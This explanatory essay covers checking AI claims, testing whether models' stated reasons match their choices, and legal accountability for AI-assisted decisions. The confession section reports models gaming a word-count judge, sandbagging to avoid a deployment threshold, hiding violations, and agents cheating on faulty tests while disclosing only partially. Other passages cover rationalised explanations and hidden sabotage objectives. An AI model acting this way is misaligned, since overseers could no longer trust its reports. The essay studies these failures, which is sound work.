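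Random checks are far more useful when a false claim fails many of them. Suppose a model outputs a table of numbers, C, as the product of two large tables, A and B. In Freivalds' test, the verifier picks a random list x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong table has at most a 1/32 chance (about 3%) of passing five tests. For tables with 100 rows and columns, multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes a million multiplications, while each test takes at most 30,000.

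People make mistakes when they carry out checks. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a badly performed check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most:

1 − c(1 − q)

The person multiplies these limits together as checks pass, and accepts the claim once the product falls to the error rate they will tolerate. They reject the claim if any check fails, so they can reject a true claim if the model replies inadequately or they make a mistake. If the model replies adequately with probability r, a true claim passes n checks with probability at least (rc)ⁿ. Each extra check lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but raises the risk of rejecting a true one.

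Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the multiplication with the same total effort. The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. With five random tests, each of which the person performs correctly just over 99% of the time, the person would accept at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones, which meets both targets. Redoing the whole multiplication is exact in principle, but a person who gets it right only 93.8% of the time could accept up to 6.2% of false claims, which is too many. These reliabilities rest on assumptions about mental effort, and redoing the multiplication would also meet both targets if it were half as demanding as assumed.

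For the guarantee to hold in general, several things must be true:

- The claim is definitely true or false, and it stays the same throughout the questioning.
- Every check that counts as evidence has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model replies.
- The person performs each check correctly at a known minimum rate.
- The model usually replies adequately when the claim is true.
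- The person can finish enough checks before running out of time or attention.

Asking the model to explain itself or following up on something suspicious may also help the person decide where to look, but the guarantee has to come from checks such as the random ones. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 in Recchia's experiment had no such checks. They could only compare the model's claims with one another and with what they already knew, which would not expose a model that was wrong but consistent. Most legal and medical questions also lack such checks, because nobody knows how likely a particular follow-up question is to expose a flaw in the answer.

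Small checks can also be hard for people. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in 2020, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with language models in both roles. For some pairs of models but not others, answers that the questioning model accepted without changes were more accurate than the rest. It has not yet been measured how reliably people would carry out the checks.

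## Asking a model for the trade-offs behind a decision

The guarantees for questioning a model apply only to claims that are definitely true or false. They don't cover a hiring shortlist, a treatment plan or a software design, because two competent people with the same facts can choose differently if they want different things. In *CritLens* (2026), a head of procurement gives the example of choosing from the same batch of printers for two departments. A design team cares most about colour accuracy and a finance department about double-sided printing speed, so the best printer for one may be a poor choice for the other.

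Suppose a hospital has $120,000 to spend on 40 infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. It asks a model to choose between three bids, and supplies an independent laboratory's safety ratings from 1 to 5:

| Bid | Price per pump | Total for 40 | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $2,500 | $100,000 | 4 |
| Birch | $2,125 | $85,000 | 3 |
| Cedar | $3,100 | $124,000 | 5 |

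The model recommends Birch and explains that it counted safety twice as much as cost.

The hospital can check much of the recommendation, even though nobody can prove that Birch is the right choice. It can compare the prices and ratings with the original documents and redo the multiplication. The budget rules out Cedar, no matter how safe it is. The hospital can also check whether the recommendation follows from the model's stated priority.

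That check is possible only if the model gives the dollar value of a cost point. If one cost point means $10,000, then counting safety twice as much makes one safety point worth $20,000. Alder is one point safer than Birch and costs only $15,000 more, so the model should have chosen Alder. But if a cost point means $5,000, a safety point is worth $10,000 and Birch is the better choice.

### What to ask for

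The hospital should therefore ask for statements specific enough to be wrong:

| Ask for | A usable reply | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Alder and Birch; Cedar is over budget | Compare the list with the bids received |
| Criteria and weights | One safety point is worth $20,000 | Apply the weights to these bids and to altered ones |
| Assumptions | Both pumps fit the tubing in stock | Ask the suppliers |
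| Evidence against the choice | The laboratory found Birch's alarm slow | Read the laboratory's report, and look for problems the model left out |
| What would change the choice | A safety rating of 5 for Alder | Change the rating and ask again |

Asking for the trade-offs in a table doesn't make them an independent check on the recommendation. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) prompted a model to write a structured self-report in the same output as its answer, and the self-report mostly repeated the prose. A model that has just argued for Birch may likewise fill in the table to favor Birch.

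### Testing a stated weight

To find the weights that fit the model's choices, the hospital can change one attribute at a time and ask again. Suppose it keeps Alder one safety point ahead, varies the price difference, and asks 20 times at each price, listing Alder first in half of them. Each question goes in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may try to stay consistent with them. The results might look like this:

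| Extra cost of Alder | Choice implied by the stated weights | Times the model chose Alder |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | Alder | 15 of 20 |
| $5,000 | Alder | 10 of 20 |
| $10,000 | Alder | 2 of 20 |
| $15,000 | Alder | 0 of 20 |
| $25,000 | Birch | 0 of 20 |

Under the model's stated weighting, in which safety counts twice as much as cost, a safety point would be worth $20,000, and the model would choose Alder at every cost difference below that. Its choices are instead evenly split at $5,000, or half a cost point, which implies that cost counts twice as much as safety.

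With more attributes, it is quicker to vary them all and fit a *logistic regression*, which finds the weights that best predict the choices. For two attributes, the equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁s + β₂c

Here p is the probability that the model chooses the pump listed first, s is that pump's lead in safety points, and c is its lead in cost points (negative if it costs more). The constant β₀ captures any tendency to choose whichever pump comes first. In this example β₀ is about 0, β₁ about 2 and β₂ about 4. Dividing β₁ by β₂ gives half a cost point again, or $5,000.

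These weights may not hold in other settings. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models responded sensibly to price. With quality held fixed, doubling the ratio of the premium product's price to the cheaper one's made models 15 percentage points less likely to choose the premium product. But changes in the context of a purchase altered how much weight models gave to price and quality, and the effects differed widely between models. The hospital should test the model with the same prompt it uses for real purchases.

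The test also doesn't show which weights are better. The hospital might decide that $5,000 is a reasonable value for a safety point. But a manager who approved Birch believing that safety came first would have done so for a false reason.

### How far stated reasons match choices

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran this kind of test on four small model families, including GPT-5-mini, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and was better than the other option on at least one. The models also named the attribute that mattered most.

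The researchers fitted weights to the choices on 400 problems and tested them on 100 others. The weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so the models were choosing fairly systematically. But the attribute a model named had the largest influence, according to the fitted weights, only 61.0% of the time.

That figure depends partly on how they measured it. When the weights predict the wrong option, the attribute they identify also favours that option, so the model's stated reason can hardly match it. Leaving those cases out would raise the match rate to at most 76%. But in most problems, the chosen option was probably better on only one or two attributes. By a rough calculation, a model that named one of those at random would match 60% to 70% of the time. The stated reasons therefore seem to contain only a little information about the choice.

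When the top two attributes had the most similar influence, models named a different top attribute from the fitted weights in 42% of cases. This fell to 11% when one attribute stood out most. Extended reasoning improved the match between models' answers and the fitted weights on all three subjects for three of the four model families, but worsened it for the fourth, Ministral.

A further experiment looked at 314 cases in which the attribute picked out by the fitted weights differed from the one the model had named. Removing the attribute picked out by the weights changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the one the model had named changed it 36% of the time. Some choices would have changed anyway, since models often answered differently when the researchers only reordered the problem. Still, the gap is good evidence that the fitted weights were the better guide to what affected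 the choice.

An average weight can hide differences between groups. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) paired 10,800 invented freelancer profiles with each of 16 project descriptions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score every pair. The profiles covered every combination of attributes, so experience, for example, was not correlated with gender or price as it might be in real applications. A simple weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Gender and ethnicity had little weight on average, but the weight given to signs of competence varied between demographic groups. A recruiter would have to fit separate weights for each group to find this difference.

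A model's stated principles seem to be a poor guide to its particular choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about a principle in general and then gave them specific cases. The share of answers that followed the principle differed by about 37 percentage points on average for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But some of these differences aren't contradictions. For example, the models had to say whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and then to play Peter and pick between two women. A model could think that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman.

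*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) also found that, in concrete conflicts, models gave more priority to established practice, personal agency and the welfare of people close by than they did in an abstract questionnaire. So the hospital will learn more by asking the model what one safety point is worth on these pumps than by asking whether it values safety.

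### Do models know their own tendencies?

Fitting weights takes hundreds of answers. Asking the model would be much easier, but it only works if the model knows its own tendencies. To test whether it does, researchers have to rule out that it is guessing from the question. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels based on their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well, so the models' success didn't show that they had special access to that activity.

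Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 buyers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth might strongly prefer low ceilings. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each buyer without showing them the weights. They then had each model make new choices as each buyer, and used these to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked it to report those weights.

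The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the buyers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

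With a correlation of 0.54, two attributes would typically be in the right order about 68% of the time, and with a correlation of 0.74, about 77%. That accuracy is useful, but too low to settle a close decision such as the one between Alder and Birch.

The same training also improved reports on preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This improvement matters more in practice, because a model choosing which pumps to buy uses weights that nobody deliberately trained into it. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, since a model that prefers large flats might guess this correctly just from knowing that most people prefer them. Even for the planted weights, the models may have learned a description of each buyer along with the choices, and recalled it when asked instead of examining their own activity.

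*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models explain their own answers slightly better than other models do. It measured how much of a predictor's possible improvement an explanation delivers. If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation delivers a quarter of the possible 20-point improvement. Models' explanations of their own answers delivered 11% to 37%, depending on the model. The study then replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger.

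Later studies found no such advantage over an observer who has a record of the model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Both improved, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from a record of their past results, and their predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 with the same records. Showing models the exact test questions raised their own score only to 0.24.

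These results are consistent, because the outside explainers in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* saw only one question and one answer. A model seems to explain itself slightly better than an outsider who knows nothing else about it, but no better than one who has studied its past decisions. The hospital would therefore do better to log the model's recommendations and fit weights to them than to rely on the model's self-reports.

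### Training models to confess

A model can also fail to follow its instructions, for example by skipping a bid, and hide this in its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report such failures separately. After the answer, a system message asks for a *confession* with three parts:

1. every explicit or implied objective that the answer should have met
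2. an assessment of whether it met each one
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. If the model cheats and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for honesty. Ordinary training, by contrast, may teach a model to hide cheating because admitting it would lower the answer's score.

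In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all answers. If it had broken its instructions in 22% of answers, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in five. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't noticed.

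The judge that scores confessions can be wrong too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty will usually still be the better strategy. If the judge would accept a false denial half the time, the model does better by confessing as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. That is likely when the model can point to exactly what it did.

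OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted its answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more honest until the model admitted nearly every failure.

The argument is weaker for subtle faults. Suppose a fault is so hard to find that a judge would believe "I followed every instruction" 99% of the time, but would accept a complicated admission only 95% of the time because the judge might not follow the explanation. The model would then earn more reward by denying the fault. A biased choice between two reasonable pumps is more like this case than the miscounted words.

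Confessions may also leave out the motive. After training, the model's confessions became worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly. The prompt included a warning that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In their tests, a second model could often detect the influence of a hint or bias better from the written reasoning than from the confession.

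Related methods change how the reporter learns or which weights it uses. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them, which made the models more likely to confess to hidden objectives in sabotage tasks. They report that questioning the trained model scored 0.98 and questioning the original model scored 0, on a scale where 1 means catching every hidden objective with no false alarms. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter therefore can't make the main answer worse, which could happen with confessions.

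Agents often disclose problems without a special report, though less often when they have cheated. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions coding tasks in which a faulty test contradicted the instructions. The final reports mentioned the conflict in about 83% of runs without cheating and 51% of runs with cheating. Agents that don't mention the conflict have rarely missed it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of 467 cheating runs. In many of the partial disclosures, the agent used neutral terms, such as a "compatibility value", and didn't admit to breaking the specification.

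### Rationalisation and the next case

A model asked for its reasons may produce a *rationalisation*, an argument made up to suit a choice that something else determined. People do this too, as Singh and colleagues note, and a model trained on human writing has plenty of examples to imitate. A detailed list of the weight given to each consideration could then make an arbitrary choice look carefully considered.

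If a model gives a rule as its reason for a decision, a second case can reveal that it doesn't follow that rule. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives an example in which GPT-5.2 must decide what a car should do if it will kill four men by continuing and four women by swerving. The model chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted the principle. A reader could not have known from the first answer alone that the explanation was false. Between 5% and 15% of explanations in the study misled all five of the models that used them to make predictions.

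A rule that passes such tests could still be a rationalisation. This hardly matters to the hospital as long as the rule keeps predicting the model's choices on similar bids, though the rule may fail on bids unlike those tested. A vague reason such as "best overall value" is worse than a false rule because no choice could contradict it.

The hospital can also set the weights before it sees the bids and apply them in a spreadsheet. Freedman and Toni tried something similar by having models score each attribute's importance separately and adding up the results. Across reordered and repeated versions of the same problem, pairs of these totals favoured the same option 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the models' direct choices. The totals didn't predict the direct choices very well, but that doesn't matter if the hospital decides by the total. If it values a safety point at $20,000, Alder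 beats Birch by $5,000, and the stated weights are the real reason because the spreadsheet used nothing else. The model can help gather the facts and question the assumptions, but someone at the hospital has to decide what a safety point is worth.

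## How disclosure supports accountability

Suppose the hospital follows the model's advice and buys Birch, and a patient dies because the pump's alarm sounded too late. Somebody will have to explain why the hospital chose that pump. *Accountability* is an arrangement in which an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and bear consequences for it. A model can't fill that role, because it can't pay compensation or lose a licence. But what it discloses can help people hold somebody else to account, provided that four steps are in place:

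| Step | At the hospital | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A record of what was decided and why | The bids, the prompt, the model's reply and the name of the manager who approved it | Nobody can tell whether the model or the manager overlooked the alarm |
| Someone able to examine it | An inspector who can read the file and understands pumps | The mistake stays in the file |
| A way to contest the decision | The patient's family can bring a claim | The inspector finds the mistake, but the family gets nothing |
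| Someone who bears the consequences | The hospital pays, or the manager loses the power to approve purchases | The hospital buys its next pumps in the same way |

Disclosed reasoning supports accountability mainly by adding to the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a fuller record that runs from the source data through the model's recommendation to the decision, the action and its effects, with a new entry whenever one agent hands work to another. Keeping the recommendation separate from the decision shows who is at fault. If the model mentioned the slow alarm and the manager ignored it, the manager is at fault. Whoever prepared the prompt is at fault if nobody gave the model the laboratory's report.

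The hospital has to make this record when the model gives its recommendation, because an explanation requested a year later would be newly written, possibly by a different version of the model. Developers also retire old models, so the hospital should test how changing the facts affects the recommendation before buying the model, and keep the results.

### What a credit agency has to explain

A mobile phone operator in Austria relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the EU's Court of Justice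 what the agency had to tell her.

The Court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. Its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), sets out these demands:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm is not enough. A full description of every step doesn't meet the standard either, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.
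- It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
- A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't block access to trade secrets as a general rule.

A simple scoring rule shows what such an explanation might look like. Suppose a lender gives every applicant 50 points, adds 3 for each year at their current address, subtracts 20 for each late payment, and lends to anyone with at least 55. An applicant with two years at her address and one late payment scores 36. The lender could tell her that she would have scored 56 without the late payment, and that with it she would have needed nine years at her address. If the late payment was somebody else's, she knows what to dispute and that winning would change the result.

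The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, which is easy to give when the lender uses a fixed formula. A lender that asks a language model to assess applications can't just pass on the model's own account, which may leave out factors that influenced the assessment. The lender could instead rerun the application several times without the late payment and report how often the model accepts it.

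The case also shows how two companies can each deny responsibility for a decision. The phone operator could blame the score, and the agency could reply that it had refused nobody. An earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA largely solved this problem. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency must then provide the explanation itself.

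### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has this right when all of the following are true:

- An organisation took a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.
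- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already gives them the same right, and no exception in EU or national law applies.

The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This may not require it to explain why the system produced its output. An employer might argue that it has complied by telling a candidate that software ranked the applications, a recruiter read the top 20, and hers came 43rd. Courts would have to decide whether the "main elements" include the reasons for the ranking.

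AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right overshadows it. The two rights overlap, but the GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means. If the recruiter weighed the ranking along with other evidence, the candidate might have a claim under Article 86 but not under the GDPR.

At present, she can't use it. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems. For systems in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 took effect unchanged on 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act, but the amendment postpones Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk.

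When the European Commission presented its proposal to member states, it explained in its slides (Council of the European Union, *Omnibus VII*, 2025) that Article 86 can be in force without having any practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. The final text postpones Article 6 in the same way, so no decision can trigger the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

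Some people may have to wait longer, because under the amended Article 111(2) the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a company avoid Article 86 indefinitely if it installs recruitment software in 2027 and never significantly changes it. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

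### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state their reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. This applies whether or not the lender uses AI. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

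Here is how four replies to the applicant with 36 points would probably fare under the two systems:

| What the lender tells her | US rule | EU ruling |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | Not enough | Not enough |
| "Late payment; length of residence" | Enough | Not enough, because it doesn't show how the data counted |
| The scoring formula alone | Not enough, because it doesn't pick out the principal reasons | Not enough in most cases |
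| The data used, the points for each item, and the fact that she would have qualified without the late payment | More than enough | Enough |

The American notice is less informative, but it reaches far more people. A lender must provide it, or at least offer it, after every refusal, even when a loan officer makes the decision. The Austrian customer had to go to court to find out what the agency was required to disclose to her.

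The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, used to publish guidance on how these duties apply to AI. A 2022 circular warned that a lender can't excuse itself by arguing that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault). The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) reports that the CFPB withdrew another circular, on the proper use of its sample refusal forms, at the same time.

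The duty to give reasons still stands because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. The notice of withdrawal also did not question the content of the guidance. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three major changes listed in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concerns the notice of reasons. A lender whose model is too opaque to yield specific reasons would therefore still break the rule by refusing credit without them, though it no longer has official guidance to that effect.

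### Lawyers and invented citations

These laws place duties on the organisation that uses the AI, while professional rules often place them on one person. In June 2025 the High Court of England and Wales dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself, using AI tools among other sources, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator. He had a duty to check the cases whatever their source, so the court didn't need to know which model had generated the fake cases or why.

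This arrangement has all four steps. The court filing is a public record with a name on it, the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to examine it, and they can challenge it before a judge, who can impose penalties. The arrangement is also fair to the lawyer, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out in an hour or two whether 45 cases exist. The threat of a penalty gives lawyers a reason to do a quick check they might otherwise skip.

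Disclosure supports accountability less well when the errors are subtler. The barristers' chambers No5 calls invented cases a distraction if people treat them as the whole problem. A real case may not support the argument it is cited for. Finding these errors means reading the judgments, which could take days for 45 cases. An opponent may not notice them, and a court that does will usually just reject the argument.

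No5 argues that checking a finished answer can never be enough, because the answer doesn't show whether the system was justified in taking each step. That is too strong as a general claim, since a Lean proof is convincing however the model found it. The argument is more persuasive for legal advice, where a client pays for a judgement that the lawyer can explain and defend.

### Physicians and the errors they miss

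American medical boards take the same approach as the courts. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards published a policy in April 2024 that holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any resulting harm. The policy accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but they still have to interpret the recommendation and justify what they do with it.

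Ashoo, a physician himself, doubts that they can reliably do so. He cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. Thirteen per cent caught none, and the group did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

The clinicians missed 84.2% of the errors, so b is 0.842 in the acceptance formula. Even if they accepted every true statement, their approval would multiply the odds that a statement is true by only about 1.2. If 90% of the statements were true to begin with, about 91% of the approved ones would be true. The clinicians' signatures would still determine who is to blame for an error, even though they have so little effect on accuracy.

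The study used simulated cases, an old model and inexperienced clinicians, who did not risk losing their licences. Physicians who face real penalties may check more carefully. But Ashoo also describes a randomised trial, published in April 2026, of physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who saw error-prone AI advice were right 76% of the time, compared with 90% in the control group. The trial can't show whether the training helped, since all the physicians had received it, but the training did not fully protect them from the AI's errors.

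Part of the difficulty is time. Ashoo finds it easy to confirm what a source contains, but judging whether the model has interpreted it properly and whether the conclusion suits the patient can mean redoing most of the work. If a physician receives 30 AI-written summaries a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes five hours.

Holding the physician responsible makes sense when a physician could have caught the error with reasonable care. But if few physicians would have caught it, punishing the one who signed won't prevent the next case. The hospital chose the software and decides how many patients each physician sees, and the developer can make the software produce fewer errors. Medical boards license physicians, not hospitals or software companies, which may be why their policy focuses on the physician. Patients would be better protected if hospitals and developers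 also had to pay for errors that a busy physician was unlikely to notice.

### Who answers for a paper

Researchers face a similar problem when AI produces results faster than people can understand them. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee allows authors to use AI but requires each submission to be public, to carry its authors' names, and to come with a video in which one of them explains the work.

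The video tests whether any author understands the argument, which a proof certificate can't do. The test is fairly weak, because an author could read out a model-written script and viewers can't question a recording. But an author who reads out such a script takes a personal risk, since colleagues can watch the video and ask about the work later.

The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October named no individual author, only "OpenAI". Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects to this in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He thinks the company kept its mathematicians anonymous to show off the creative powers of its product. He is more troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before other mathematicians could examine the solutions.

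Friedman believes the Lean-checked results, but he regards this as trusting an authority until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who believes nothing without being compelled to. At a seminar, a colleague can raise an objection and the speaker has to answer it. Lean automates part of the sceptic's role, but it can't ask why a step is there or what else the method might prove.

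OpenAI is still an identifiable company, and it retracted three of the papers when an error came to light. But there was no named person whom a reader could ask to explain them. Even a named person can't always explain the work. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a named mathematician behind it, but he can answer only for how he produced and checked it, because nobody yet understands it as a whole.

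### Contestable reasons or outcome audits

An official who refuses a permit has to give reasons, but they may not be the ones that led to the refusal. A judge may write an opinion that leaves out an early hunch about who was lying. Appeal courts rarely investigate these unstated influences. They ask whether the facts and the law support the decision, and the losing party can challenge the written reasons on those grounds. Some people conclude that an AI system's reasons can be useful in the same way, even if they don't describe what caused its output.

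The case of the applicant with 36 points supports this view. If the lender cites a late payment that never happened, she can prove the mistake and demand a new decision, whatever went on inside the model. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. Reasons also commit the lender to some extent, because another applicant with the same record can ask why it treated her differently.

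The opposing view is that unfaithful reasons hide the real grounds for a decision. Suppose the late payment is real, but the model refused the applicant because of her neighbourhood. The letter is accurate about her record, so she has nothing to dispute. She pays every bill on time for two years, applies again and gets another refusal, with a different stated reason.

The comparison with officials also has limits. A judge who can't write a convincing opinion for a decision may start to doubt it, but a language model can produce a fluent justification for either result in seconds. A lawyer can also cross-examine an official under oath, with penalties for lying, but can't do this to a model.

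People who hold this second view put more trust in an *outcome audit*, which examines the pattern of decisions instead of the reasons for each one. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two neighbourhoods whose applicants have similar incomes and payment histories. It refuses 200 from the first and 320 from the second. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large. Each of the 320 refusal letters might cite a real weakness in the application, so no single letter would reveal the problem.

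But the audit can't identify which of the 320 were among the 120 or so extra refusals. It also needs many similar cases, so it would be useless for a hospital that buys pumps once every ten years. And the auditor has to decide which differences between applicants are legitimate. If people in the second neighbourhood move house more often, a rule that favours years at one address will lead to more refusals there, even if it doesn't use the neighbourhood. The auditor can't determine from the figures whether that is unfair, because that is a question about values.

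In the United States, an April 2026 amendment to Regulation B made such an audit less powerful. The amendment removed the "effects test", and the rule now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise liability for *disparate impact*, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group, such as people of one race, more than others. Under the new rule, a gap in refusal rates between such groups does not by itself violate the Act. The gap could still help to show that a lender intentionally treated similar people differently, but a regulator would need further evidence, which unfaithful reasons would make harder to find.

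Audits seem the better way to discover hidden grounds when lenders and others make thousands of similar decisions, but reasons are more useful to an individual who wants a decision changed. The two also work well together, because an auditor can test the reasons. A regulator could take a sample of refused applications, correct every weakness cited in the refusal letters, and run the applications through the same model. If most are still refused, the letters left out something that mattered, and the regulator can demand an explanation from the lender. This test is possible only if the lender has kept the applications, the letters and a working copy of the model.
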